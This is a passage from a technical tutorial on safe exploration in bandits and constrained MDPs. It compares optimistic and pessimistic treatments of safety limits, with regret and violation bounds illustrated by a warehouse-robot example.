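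*Stage-wise* conservative bandits, introduced by Khezeli and Bitar in 2019, apply the requirement to each round separately. In the same example, every shift must have at least a 0.882 chance of no collision, which rules out C but allows B. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) gives a method that explores without a surplus. It makes small random changes to the baseline action until the data show that bolder actions are safe, so it requires actions that can be blended, such as doses. It runs the baseline about ln T times in T rounds, where the earlier analysis allowed about √T. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses the stage-wise form.

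This constraint applies to a treatment's expected effect, so a treatment that is nearly as good as the standard one on average can still harm the patient who receives it. Moradipari and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that, with this constraint, experimentation doesn't harm any single patient.

### Questions to ask about "zero violation"

The term "hard constraint" has several meanings. Zuo and Stradi (2026) use it in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* for a limit on expected cost in every episode, while Roknilamouki and colleagues use it for a limit at every step. Yu and colleagues use "hard constraint violation" to mean the positive sum, which their method allows to grow as √K.

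Before each episode, the method of Zuo and Stradi may choose at random between a known safe policy and an uncertain one, with odds that keep the average harm within the limit. With the original upper bounds on harm, 0.07 for A and 0.45 for C, the robot could run C about once in 13 episodes. Every episode would count as safe, because the limit applies to the average over the random choice. But the chance of a collision would be 0.25 in any episode that used C. Warehouse operators who find this unacceptable need a limit on each policy the robot runs.

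A learner can't tell that an unfamiliar action is unsafe without trying it, so Müller and colleagues conclude that exploring an unknown constrained MDP without violations is impossible unless something is known in advance. Roknilamouki and colleagues assume a known safe action in every state. Dragazis and Pacchiano don't need the user to supply a safe action, because a dose of zero is always safe in their model. Zuo and Stradi compare eight results, and all seven with zero violation assume a known safety margin. The eighth does not, and its bound on total violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. In the warehouse, policy D has the largest margin, 0.09, so 1/ρ⁴ is about 15,000.

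One version of the method in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with an estimation phase that may run unsafe policies, although the paper's subtitle includes "zero constraint violation". The total violation can be as high as the length of that phase multiplied by the largest possible violation in one episode. Every episode after the phase is safe. The warehouse robot could skip such a phase because it already has a record of policy A, which took 1,600 episodes and 32 collisions to collect.

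## Treating the safety limit optimistically

The warehouse robot needs a rule for policies such as B and C, whose harm intervals extend to both sides of the limit. *Double optimism* gives them the benefit of the doubt. The learner is optimistic about harm as well as reward, so it may run any policy that could still be safe. Before each episode it does the following:

1. Keep every policy whose lower bound on harm is within the limit.
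2. Of the policies kept, run the one with the highest upper bound on reward.
3. Add the results to the data and update the bounds.

In the original records, every policy's lower bound on harm is within the limit, so all four are plausibly safe. The robot runs C, which has the highest upper bound on reward. As in the elimination example, the data rule out C for harm at its 178th episode. The robot then switches to B and stays with it, because B's upper bound on reward never falls as low as A's 0.55.

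Over its 178 episodes, C is expected to cause about 45 collisions, 27 more (178 × 0.15) than a policy exactly at the limit. About 15 of these excess collisions come from the 100 episodes already on record and 12 from the 78 new ones. The excess stops growing once the robot switches to B, which is in fact safe. The Lagrangian robot kept returning to C and reached a total excess of 176 collisions after 10,000 episodes.

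The robot doesn't know that B is safe when it switches, and confirming it still takes 10,000 episodes of B.

The rule works because data correct optimistic estimates of harm in the same way as optimistic estimates of reward. If the confidence intervals contain the true values, step 1 never removes the best safe policy. An unsafe policy that survives step 1 has a lower bound on harm within the limit, so its true harm exceeds the limit by no more than the width of its interval. It can therefore stay in use only while that interval is wide, and every episode that uses it narrows the interval. The rule doesn't require a policy known in advance to be safe.

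With the margin 2/√n, the learner needs about 4/g² episodes to exclude a policy whose harm exceeds the limit by g. By then, the total excess harm is about 4/g. The table gives these values for policies that start with no records and look the most rewarding throughout.

| True chance of a collision | Episodes before exclusion | Expected collisions | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
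| 0.25 (policy C) | 178 | 45 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Policies slightly over the limit cause the most excess harm in total because they stay in use for so long, even though each episode is only a little more dangerous than the warehouse permits. Very dangerous policies are dropped quickly, but even one that crashes every time gets five trials.

### How many unsafe trials a bandit learner makes

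Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, analysed this procedure for a short list of options. They count each round's loss as the larger of the shortfall in reward and the excess harm, so C loses 0.15 per episode even though it earns more than B. They proved that the expected number of unsafe trials in T rounds grows only as ln T. The procedure can reject an option that is both unsafe and less rewarding than the best safe one on either ground, and whichever is easier to establish determines how long the option stays in use.

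No method can do much better in the long run. For options that fail on both reward and harm, the lower bound allows an improvement of at most a factor of two, which would come from combining the evidence on the two instead of testing them separately.

In one of their simulations, the limit was 0.50 and the only unsafe option had a risk of 0.60. Over 50,000 rounds, double optimism ran the unsafe option about 550 times, while two earlier methods ran it at least 8,000 times. Both earlier methods choose mixtures of options and apply the limit to the mixture's average risk. One of them is pessimistic about harm, so the comparison is stronger evidence against mixtures than for optimism.

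A second simulation used efficacy and infection rates from a trial of secukinumab, the arthritis drug that Cai and Kandasamy also studied. With infections limited to 21%, the best dose was 75 mg, which was 46.9% effective with an infection rate of 18.4%. The 300 mg dose was 53.7% effective, but its infection rate was 29.3%. The main term of the theoretical bound allows about 880 of 50,000 patients to receive unsafe doses, and the simulated numbers stayed within the bound.

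These results depend heavily on where the limit lies. If the limit were 20%, the 150 mg dose would be barely unsafe, with an infection rate of 20.9%. Chen and colleagues expected that the learner would need about 100,000 patients before it gave that dose to fewer than a third of them. Few drug trials are close to that size, so patients would keep receiving the dose until the trial ended.

Thompson sampling works for reward here but needs a change to handle harm. If the best safe policy's harm is exactly at the limit, a random draw from the learner's beliefs about that harm lands above the limit about half the time, however much data the learner has. The learner would then exclude the best policy in about half of all rounds, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing the limit with a low percentile of the learner's beliefs instead of a random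 draw. This version had the lowest regret and the fewest unsafe trials of the three they simulated on the drug data.

### Planning optimistically in a constrained MDP

In an MDP, the learner has too many policies to check one by one. It also can't plan backwards from the last step as UCBVI does, because whether a risky action is acceptable in one state depends on how much of the permitted cost the policy uses elsewhere. Efroni and colleagues solve this with OptCMDP, which plans each episode by *linear programming*, a standard method for problems in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns.

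The unknowns are visit frequencies. For each step h, state s and action a, q_h(s,a) is the probability that the robot is in that state at that step and takes that action. A policy's expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the planning problem is

$$\max_q \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \alpha$$

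where r is the reward, c the cost and α the limit. Further constraints keep the frequencies consistent, so that the probability of being in a state equals the total probability of arriving there from the previous step. To recover the policy, the learner divides the frequency of each action in a state by the frequency of the state.

OptCMDP uses the upper bound on each reward and the lower bound on each cost, and lets the transition probabilities vary within their margins. Multiplying unknown frequencies by unknown probabilities would make the problem nonlinear. The programme therefore works with the frequency z of each combination of state, action and next state s′. The upper margin, for example, then becomes a linear constraint:

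$$z_h(s,a,s') \le \left(\hat{p}_h(s'|s,a) + \beta\right) \sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y)$$

Suppose 100 of 400 left turns at the warehouse junction led into the crowded aisle. With the same collision rates as before (0.50 in the crowded aisle and 0.01 elsewhere), a policy that always turns left has an estimated collision rate of 0.13, which is over the limit. But the margin of 0.10 allows the chance of entering the crowded aisle to be as low as 0.15, which gives a collision rate of 0.084. The optimistic plan may therefore keep turning left. The data rule out that policy only after about 910 left turns. Even then, the robot may turn left some of the time, because the programme can choose a random policy and the limit applies to its average collision rate.

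If a safe policy exists and the intervals hold, the programme always has a solution. The true transition probabilities are within the margins, and under them the best safe policy meets the limit at the true costs, so it also meets it at the lower bounds. A programme that used plain estimates could leave the robot without a policy to run, because an unlucky series of collisions could raise every policy's estimated cost above the limit.

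OptCMDP's regret and its positive sum of violations have the same √K bound over K episodes. Efroni and colleagues count only shortfalls in reward, so an unsafe episode that earns more than the best safe policy can't offset a poor one. In each episode, the margins at the states and actions along the robot's path limit both the shortfall and the excess cost. A margin after n visits is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n over N visits is about 2√N. This sum is about 200 for 10,000 visits and 400 for 40,000, so quadrupling the visits only doubles the total.

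The guarantee is weak in small problems. With ten states, five steps per episode, and actions that can lead to any state, the bound after 10,000 episodes is at least 25,000 even without its logarithmic factors. That is half the largest possible total cost of 50,000.

A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, keeps the estimated transition probabilities and subtracts a bonus from the cost of each uncertain step. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this reduces the number of unknowns from about a billion to about a million. However, the bonuses can produce impossible values, such as negative total costs. Backward planning can cut these off, but Efroni and colleagues found no way to do so in a linear programme. As a result, although the main term of the bound is the same as for OptCMDP, the part that doesn't grow with K is about 15 million in the small problem with four actions, compared with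 about 8,000 for OptCMDP.

### Why a continuous range of actions is harder

With a finite list of policies, the robot eventually excludes the unsafe ones and the violations stop. When it can choose any speed within a range, it also has to find the exact limit. Chen and colleagues show, for linear bandits, that this makes even simple-looking problems difficult.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1. Its reward is x, its expected harm is ax, and the limit on harm is 0.25. The unknown a is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the fastest safe speed is either about 0.505 or about 0.495. Standing still is clearly wasteful and full speed is clearly unsafe, but the robot needs on the order of 10,000 noisy trials to tell the two values of a apart. At a speed of 0.5, it loses about 0.005 of reward per trial if a is 0.495, or exceeds the limit by 0.0025 per trial if a is 0.505. Over 10,000 trials,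 the total is a regret of about 50 or a violation of 25. For a longer run of T trials, we can choose two values of a that are closer together, and the total grows as √T.

Chen and colleagues proved that for every method, there is some problem of this kind on which its regret or its violation is at least of order √T. If the limit were known exactly, an optimistic method could keep its regret to order log² T on the same problems.

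A learner can still choose which of the two errors to make. DOSLB (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Linear Bandit) allows violations. It treats an action as permissible if at least one choice of harm weights in its confidence ellipsoids makes the action safe, then takes the permissible action with the highest optimistic reward. Under a mild condition on the geometry of the limits, its regret is of order log² T and its violation is of order √T.

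The regret is low because DOSLB soon learns which limits restrict the best action. After that, it nearly always chooses an action on the optimistic edge of those limits, at or slightly beyond the true edge, where the reward is at least as high as the best safe reward. The excess harm in round t is no more than the remaining uncertainty, which shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the total excess harm over T rounds is at most of order √T. With a finite list of actions, there is no edge to locate, and total regret and total excess harm are both of order log² T.

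Chen and colleagues tested DOSLB for 10,000 rounds on a problem with two features and an unknown limit of 0.5. They compared it with Safe-LTS, a Thompson sampling method that takes only actions the data show to be safe.

| | DOSLB | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | near 0 in most runs, about 100 in a few | over 7,000 on average |
| Total violation | about 800 | 0 |

The best safe action earns 2 per round, so Safe-LTS lost more than a third of the 20,000 reward available. Safe-LTS stayed about 0.3 below the limit on average, while DOSLB exceeded it by an average of 0.08 per round, or 16%. Chen and colleagues describe this violation as almost four times smaller than the regret of Safe-LTS, but by their figures it is nearly nine times smaller. The ratio means little because it compares harm with reward.

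### Thompson sampling with constraints

Choosing the exact DOSLB action is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. For their simulation, Chen and colleagues replaced the ellipsoids with slightly larger boxes. The learner then had to solve (2d)^(U+1) small optimisation problems per round, where d is the number of features and U is the number of unknown limits. With two features and one unknown limit, that is 16 problems per round, and with ten features and five unknown limits it is 64 million.

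*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) avoids this search. Its method, COLTS, adds random noise to the estimated weights for reward and harm, then finds the best action as if the noisy weights were correct. If the other restrictions on actions are also linear, this takes a single linear programme.

The difficulty is choosing the noise. If each limit gets its own independent noise, the best action has to look safe on all of them at once, which happens in only about one draw in a thousand with ten limits and an even chance on each. Gangrade and Saligrama instead draw a single random vector, scale it to the remaining uncertainty, add it to the reward weights and subtract it from the weights of every limit. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding then also makes it look safer on every limit, and this happens with a probability that doesn't depend on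 the number of limits.

A single draw may still leave no action that looks safe, so one version, R-COLTS, makes several draws in each round and uses the one with the highest predicted reward. The number of draws per round grows only as log T. R-COLTS doesn't require the learner to know a safe action. Its regret and violation are both of order √(d³T). This is √d times the worst-case rate for exact double optimism, or about three times with ten features. Another version, E-COLTS, solves only one programme per round, but it adds some random exploration and requires that some action be safe by a margin. Gangrade and Saligrama also adapt the method to guarantee safety when the learner does know a safe action.

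### When the limit is uncertain too

All of these methods take the limit as given. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider a learner that has to estimate it, such as a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads in bad weather. In their model, the learner receives a noisy reading of the limit at every step and averages recent readings to get an interval. It averages over a fixed fraction of the run so far, so it gradually discards old readings while the number it uses keeps growing. This is meant to handle changing conditions, but their formula for the interval's width has no term for drift.

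The SPOT algorithm can use either the most lenient or the strictest limit in the interval. Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.15. If the robot uses the most lenient limit, 0.15, along with an optimistic estimate of C's collision rate, it keeps C for about 400 episodes instead of 178. If the true limit is 0.10, the expected excess grows from 27 collisions to 60.

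Zuo and He proved that regret and violation are both of order √T with either choice. They conclude that strict limits reduce both violations and reward, which is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it. With a single limit, the two bounds on violation have nearly the same form, and the bound for the lenient choice has an extra term. Both bounds apply to the signed sum of violations, so the strict choice doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe. The learner can also use a weighted average of the two limits, but the theorems don't cover that case.

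### Are small violations acceptable?

Chen and colleagues defend double optimism on practical grounds. Many limits mark a point on a continuous scale, and a slightly larger drop in a patient's liver function has nearly the same effect as the permitted one. Engineers also often build in wide safety factors. Finally, the limit applies to an average, so some patients react badly even to a dose that meets it, and a slightly higher average will barely change how many do.

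Chen and colleagues' theory supports this argument. If people can tolerate exceeding the limit by up to ε, the total violation beyond that tolerance grows only as log² T. This holds for every ε at once, so the learner doesn't need to be told the tolerance. In the simulation with a limit of 0.5, violations of more than 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000. Methods that guarantee safety need a known safe starting point and can lose far more reward, so they recommend optimism for systems that can tolerate some violation.

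But this argument applies only to small excesses, and the early ones are often large. Policy C collides at two and a half times the permitted rate, and all of its excess comes before the robot switches to B. In the simulation, the last 5,000 rounds can have added only slightly more than 250 to the total violation of 800, so the first 5,000 exceeded the limit by an average of about 0.11, or 22%. If violations grow as √K, half of the total falls in the first quarter of the episodes.

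A safety factor also doesn't help if the people who set the limit have already relied on it. If the warehouse chose 0.10 because it considers 0.12 unacceptable, the robot has very little room to exceed the limit.

The early violations affect particular people and equipment, while the benefits go mostly to those who come later. In their work on short lists of options, Chen and colleagues explicitly accept a somewhat higher risk of side effects for a few patients if it helps to find a drug that works for the population. The patients who receive the harmful doses may not agree, and a bound on the total violation doesn't show how badly any one of them could be harmed.

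The operator can reduce this early harm without giving up double optimism. If 1,000 warehouses start from the same records and learn separately, they will have about 12,000 excess collisions in total, compared with about 12 if one warehouse learns first and the others use its data. Tighter confidence intervals also help. With the betting intervals, C's lower bound on harm is already 0.098 after 100 episodes, and the robot would drop C after about four more. It would have about one further collision with C, compared with 20 under the simple 2/√n margin.

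## Treating the safety limit pessimistically while staying optimistic about reward

Double optimism lets the robot run policies that turn out to be unsafe. An operator who can't accept this can have the robot judge harm by its upper bounds while still judging reward optimistically. Researchers call this combination *optimism-pessimism*. Before each episode, the robot does the following:

1. Keep every policy whose upper bound on harm is within the limit.
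2. Of the policies kept, run the one with the highest upper bound on reward.
3. Add the results to the data and update the bounds.

If the intervals hold, a policy's true harm is no higher than its upper bound, so every policy that passes step 1 is safe. At least one policy has to pass before the first episode, so these methods need a baseline policy.

In the original records, only A passes, with an upper bound on harm of 0.07. As the robot runs A, A's intervals narrow, but B's upper bound stays at 0.18 because episodes of A provide no data on B. Confirming that B is safe would take 10,000 episodes of B, and the robot never runs B again. It stays safe, but it loses 0.10 of a shift per episode indefinitely compared with running B.

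Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, point out that any learner choosing from a list of unrelated options can't estimate an option's harm without running it, and running it may break the limit. The learner can avoid this problem if data on safe options also carries information about the others, or if the limit applies to a random mixture of options rather than to each one.

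### Moving outward from a known safe set

Suppose the robot can choose any speed from 0 to 1, and its expected harm is its speed multiplied by a rate known only to be at most 0.5. With a harm limit of 0.10, speeds up to 0.2 are known to be safe before the robot has any data. If the true rate is 0.2, the fastest safe speed is 0.5.

After 10,000 trips at speed 0.2, the margin 2/√n on harm is 0.02, so the margin on the rate is 0.10. The rate is then at most 0.30, so speeds up to 0.33 are safe. After another 10,000 trips at that speed, the robot can go up to 0.40. Faster trips reveal more about the rate because the harm they cause is larger relative to the noise. The robot's speed approaches 0.5 without exceeding it.

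Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, does this for linear bandits with any number of features. It never observes harm directly. It observes only the reward, but a known formula connects harm to the same unknown weights. The algorithm has two phases:

- **Pure exploration.** The learner takes random actions from the set that is safe for every weight vector up to a known maximum length.
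- **Safe exploration and exploitation.** The learner builds a confidence ellipsoid and keeps only actions that are safe for every weight vector in it. Among these, it takes the action with the best optimistic reward.

The regret depends on where the best safe action lies. If it lies exactly on the limit, the learner can only approach it. A first phase of n rounds adds regret of order n and leaves an uncertainty of about 1/√n about the position of the limit, which adds regret of about that size in each remaining round. Over T rounds, the total is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is of the same order. For a million rounds, exploration takes about 10,000 rounds and leaves an uncertainty of about 0.01, which adds about another 10,000 in regret over the remaining rounds. Without a safety limit, the regret would be of order √T, or about 1,000.

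If the best action is inside the safety limit by a gap that the learner knows, the first phase can end once the uncertainty is smaller than that gap. This takes a number of rounds proportional to ln T, and the regret returns to order √T. Amani and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the gap while exploring, but they don't analyze its regret separately.

Pacchiano and colleagues later obtained √T regret even when the best action is at the safety limit. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, uses separate observations of harm and requires that the learner can take any action on the line between the baseline and each other action. Drug doses usually satisfy this condition, since a doctor can give half or a tenth of a dose, but the four finished driving policies do not.

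*Gaussian processes* extend the idea beyond linear problems. They assume that similar actions have similar effects, and give each action an estimate with a margin that grows with the action's distance from those already tried. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause in 2015, starts from a few safe settings and adds a new one when its cautious estimate meets the limit. It runs some of its trials near the edge of the safe set, where the results can enlarge the set most. Amani and colleagues describe such methods as promising in robotics, but note that they have convergence proofs rather than regret bounds. These methods can also fail when the effect of an action changes abruptly. For example, if a robot's brakes stop holding above a certain speed, trials just below that speed won't reveal the problem.

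### Mixing with the baseline

In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), the learner instead draws its action at random in each round, and only the average harm over the possible draws has to stay within the limit.

If the robot runs A with probability p and B otherwise, its average harm is at most 0.07p + 0.18(1 − p). This is within 0.10 when p is at least 0.08/0.11, or about 73%. The robot can therefore run B in up to 27% of episodes before it knows that B is safe. The same calculation works for the other policies.

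| Policy mixed with A | Share of A | Share of the other policy | Average upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 0.55 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 0.59 |
| C | 92% | 8% | 0.58 |
| D | 25% | 75% | 0.44 |

OPB, the algorithm for a short list of options, picks the mixture with the highest average upper bound on reward. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with one limit, the learner never needs to mix more than two options, so it can find the best mixture quickly.

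The robot picks the mixture with B. As the intervals narrow, the permitted share of B rises. If the observed averages stay at their true values, B's upper bound on harm falls to the limit after about 12,600 episodes, of which about 9,600 use B and 3,000 use A. The robot loses about 300 shifts of work compared with running B throughout. Its average chance of a collision over this period is 0.066.

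The limit applies only to the average, so a mixture that includes C can also pass. The robot chooses B at first. Once B's upper bound is below 0.10, the robot adds some C while keeping the average within the limit, because the best mixture runs C in two episodes out of 17. An operator who wants every policy to be safe can't use this method.

### Why pessimism requires a larger reward bonus

Pessimism about harm undermines the usual argument for optimism. That argument assumes the best policy is available to choose, which ensures that the chosen policy's upper bound is at least as high as the best policy's true value. Under optimism-pessimism, the cautious safety test may exclude the best policy for a long time.

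Pacchiano and colleagues repair the argument by giving the learner a larger bonus for uncertain rewards than the confidence intervals alone would require. Let d be the safety margin of the baseline, and let u be the margin of error on the best policy's harm. If the best policy is exactly at the limit, its upper bound on harm may be as much as 2u over it. Mixed with the baseline, it passes if its share is no more than

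$$\frac{d}{d + 2u}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, this mixture earns at most 2u/(d + 2u) less than the best policy. An extra reward bonus of 2u/d on the best policy, multiplied by that policy's share in the mixture, exactly offsets this maximum loss. The mixture's optimistic value is then at least the best policy's true value, as needed for the argument. To include both this bonus and the ordinary one, the learner has to multiply its reward margins by 1 + 2/d.

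For A, whose true margin is 0.08, this factor is 26. The upper bounds on reward become 1.80 for A, 3.20 for B, 5.90 for C and 2.90 for D, and the best mixture becomes 25% A and 75% D. The robot would spend most of its time on D, even though the original intervals show that D does less work than A. An engineer would probably keep the ordinary margins and give up the theorem's guarantee.

With the larger bonus, OPB's regret over T rounds is of order √(mT)/d for m options. OPLB, the version for linear bandits, has regret of order √T/d multiplied by the number of features. OPLB assumes the baseline's harm is known exactly, so the baseline always passes the test and no waiting period is needed, but the best mixture can be very hard to compute.

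The 2024 paper improves these bounds by replacing 1/d with (1 − r)/d, where r is the baseline's reward. The learner loses less reward by relying on a high-reward baseline, so it needs a smaller bonus to make up for the loss. With A's reward of 0.50, the factor for the bonus falls from 26 to 13.5.

### OptPess-LP: no violation in an MDP

In an MDP, policies share states and actions, so data on the baseline also help to evaluate policies that differ from it in only a few places. OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, uses this to explore with no violation. In addition to the baseline policy, the learner needs to know the baseline's expected cost, although an extension removes this second requirement. Before each episode, it does the following:

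1. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from past visits.
2. Raise the cost of each step by (1 + H|S|)β, the cautious correction from the section on confidence bounds.
3. Raise the reward of each step by an even larger multiple of β:

$$\left(1 + H|\mathcal{S}| + \frac{4H(1 + H|\mathcal{S}|)}{d}\right)\beta$$

4. Recalculate the baseline's cost with the raised costs. If the result is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit, run the baseline.
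5. Otherwise, use a linear programme to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit, and run it.

H is the number of steps, |S| is the number of states, and β is the margin for a single estimate. The last term in step 3 has the same purpose as the 2/d in the bandit bonus.

The fourth step is needed because the learner's early estimates are so uncertain that the cautious calculation puts every policy over the limit, even the baseline, which the learner already knows is safe. Running the baseline reduces this uncertainty. Once the baseline's cautious cost falls below the midpoint, policies that differ slightly from it also pass the test, and the learner can start to move away from the baseline.

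Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ no episode violates the limit. They divide the regret into three parts. The number of episodes that use the baseline has a fixed upper limit of order H⁴|S|³|A|/d² for margins up to 1, apart from logarithms. The larger reward bonus ensures that the optimistic value of the chosen policy is never below the true value of the best one, so the second part is never positive. The third part is the difference between the chosen policy's optimistic and true values, which shrinks as data accumulate. Over K episodes, the total regret is of order

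$$\frac{H^3}{d}\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|^3 |\mathcal{A}| K}$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with K except through logarithms.

In practice, the learner may never get past the fourth step. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 100,000 episodes and a δ of 0.05, β is still about 0.016 at the end, even if the baseline repeats the same states and actions in every episode and so always adds to the same ten counts. The correction is 101 times β, or about 1.6 per step and 16 per episode. An episode's cost can't exceed 10, so the baseline still looks unsafe after 100,000 episodes, and the learner has run only the baseline.

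If the baseline's expected cost is 1 below the limit, the correction has to fall below 0.5 per episode, which takes more than 130 million episodes. At that point, the reward bonus is still about 2 per step, although a step can earn at most 1. The guarantee of no violation therefore holds in any realistic run, but only because the robot does nothing new.

### Shortening the wait

Later algorithms reduced these requirements in several ways. DOPE, which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, improved how regret depends on the number of states, and DOPE+ (2025) improved how it depends on the length of an episode. (DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", but both algorithms are pessimistic about harm and differ from double optimism.) By the account of Zuo and Stradi, the main term for DOPE+ with |S| states and |A| actions is

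$$\frac{H^{5/2}\,|\mathcal{S}|}{d}\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K}$$

With 10 states and 10 steps, the main term for DOPE+ is ten times smaller than the one for OptPess-LP. But DOPE+ also has a fixed term of H⁵|S|³|A|/d², which is 400 million in this problem when d is 1. Since an episode can earn a reward of at most 10, the bound guarantees nothing before 40 million episodes, even if we ignore its logarithmic factors.

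S-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, avoids the waiting period by mixing. It plans with an optimistic estimate of harm, so the policy it finds may be unsafe, and then calculates a cautious upper bound w on that policy's cost. If w is above the limit α, it runs the baseline with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{w - \alpha}{w - b}$$

where b is an upper bound on the baseline's cost. For A and B in the warehouse, this is again 0.08/0.11, or 73%. In the ten-step problem, suppose the limit is 2 and the baseline costs 1. Even if the learner knows nothing about the new policy and sets w to the maximum of 10, it can run that policy in one episode out of nine from the start.

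Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √T/d² over T episodes for baselines with a margin d of at most 1. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi reduced it to √T/d with a better analysis of the same algorithm. The mixing rule makes the baseline's share times its margin equal the new policy's share times its possible excess. In the warehouse, these products are 0.73 × 0.03 and 0.27 × 0.08, both about 0.022. The possible excess therefore adds to the total use of the baseline only in proportion to how often the learner runs the new policy, and each such run reduces the excess. The earlier proof assumed the smallest possible share of the new policy in every episode, which added another factor of 1/d.

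*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) handles problems with too many states to list by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features. Its algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, scores each action by an optimistic estimate of its reward plus a weight λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, then picks actions at random, favoring high scores. If even the largest permitted λ gives a policy whose pessimistic safety estimate for the whole episode misses the limit, the algorithm runs the baseline. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the range of possible values to find a small λ that meets the limit. According to the paper, this was the first method for this problem to combine regret of order √K with no violation in any episode. The best earlier method allowed violations and needed computing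 time of order K^H.

Kitamura and colleagues also show that the algorithm runs the baseline only when it is uncertain about the baseline's safety, and that the number of such episodes grows only as ln K. But with ten features, ten steps and a margin of 1, the factor multiplying ln K is on the order of ten million. The main term of the regret bound falls below the maximum possible reward only after about 100 billion episodes. These algorithms need much less computing time than their predecessors, but their theoretical guarantees are still very weak for the number of episodes a robot can run.

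### The price of guaranteed safety

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2020 that for m options and a baseline with margin d, no method can guarantee regret below the order of

$$\max\left(\sqrt{mT},\; \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

The second part is also roughly the number of trials needed to measure harm to within d. It is about 156 for A's true margin of 0.08 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01.

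The methods had regret of order √T/d, but the √T term in the lower bound had no 1/d factor. In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues still described whether a better method could remove that factor as an open question.

The lower bound that Zuo and Stradi proved a year later suggests that none can. Suppose the most productive policy causes collisions at a rate of either 0.1000 or 0.1003. With a limit of 0.10, the policy is safe only in the first case. A million episodes aren't enough to tell these rates apart reliably, so to be safe in both cases, the robot has to mix in a more cautious policy in every episode. If the most cautious policy has a margin of 0.09, as D does, its share must be at least 0.0003/0.0903, which adds up to about 3,300 episodes out of a million. If the productive policy is in fact safe, all the work lost in those episodes is regret. In general, the loss is of order √T/ρ, where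 ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. The argument holds even if rewards never change, so it applies to the problems that Kitamura and colleagues and Pacchiano and colleagues study.

The bound has ρ where earlier methods had d, and d can be much smaller. An operator may know only a policy that is barely safe, although a much safer one exists. *MA-OPS*, the new algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, first looks for the safer policy:

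1. Use optimistic estimates of cost to find the policy with the largest possible margin. Its optimistic margin is at least ρ.
2. If the known baseline has at least half that margin, keep the baseline and stop.
3. Otherwise, use cautious estimates to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's margin. If this is at least half the optimistic figure, make the new policy the baseline and stop.
4. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the old baseline by the S-OPS rule until the new policy has run once, then update the estimates and return to step 1.

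With high probability, every episode of the search respects the limit, and the final baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2. The learner then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the rest of the run. The total regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}$$

where the second term comes from the search. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe method can improve on either term, apart from logarithms.

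The second term arises because a learner with a poor baseline can test new policies only occasionally. Suppose one of two unfamiliar policies has a margin of ρ and the other exceeds the limit by a similar amount, and the learner doesn't know which is which. A mixture that is safe in both cases can include them in only about d/ρ of episodes. Telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² trials, so the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, it can test in about one episode in ten and needs about 100 tests, which takes about 1,000 episodes.

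The table compares the methods for those margins and a million episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, so the numbers show only the effect of the margins.

| Method | Order of regret | With T = 1,000,000, d = 0.01, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE+ | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √T/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 11,000 |

Before Zuo and Stradi's improvement, the bound for S-OPS would have been ten million, which is more than the total reward available if each episode can earn at most 1.

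For the warehouse, a larger margin isn't always better. D has the largest margin but does the least work. Suppose the robot has learned that D's chance of a collision is at most 0.05. With D as its baseline, it could run B in 38% of episodes, instead of 27% with A, and so collect data on B 1.4 times as fast. But the mixture of D and B completes 0.42 of a shift per episode, compared with 0.53 for A and B, so the robot would lose about 2.5 times as much work per episode. The analysis of MA-OPS doesn't account for this because it counts every baseline episode as a total loss. The ratio (1 − r)/d from the 2024 paper does include the baseline's reward. With the true values, it is 6.3 for A and 7.8 for D, so it correctly favours A.

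### Learning without a baseline

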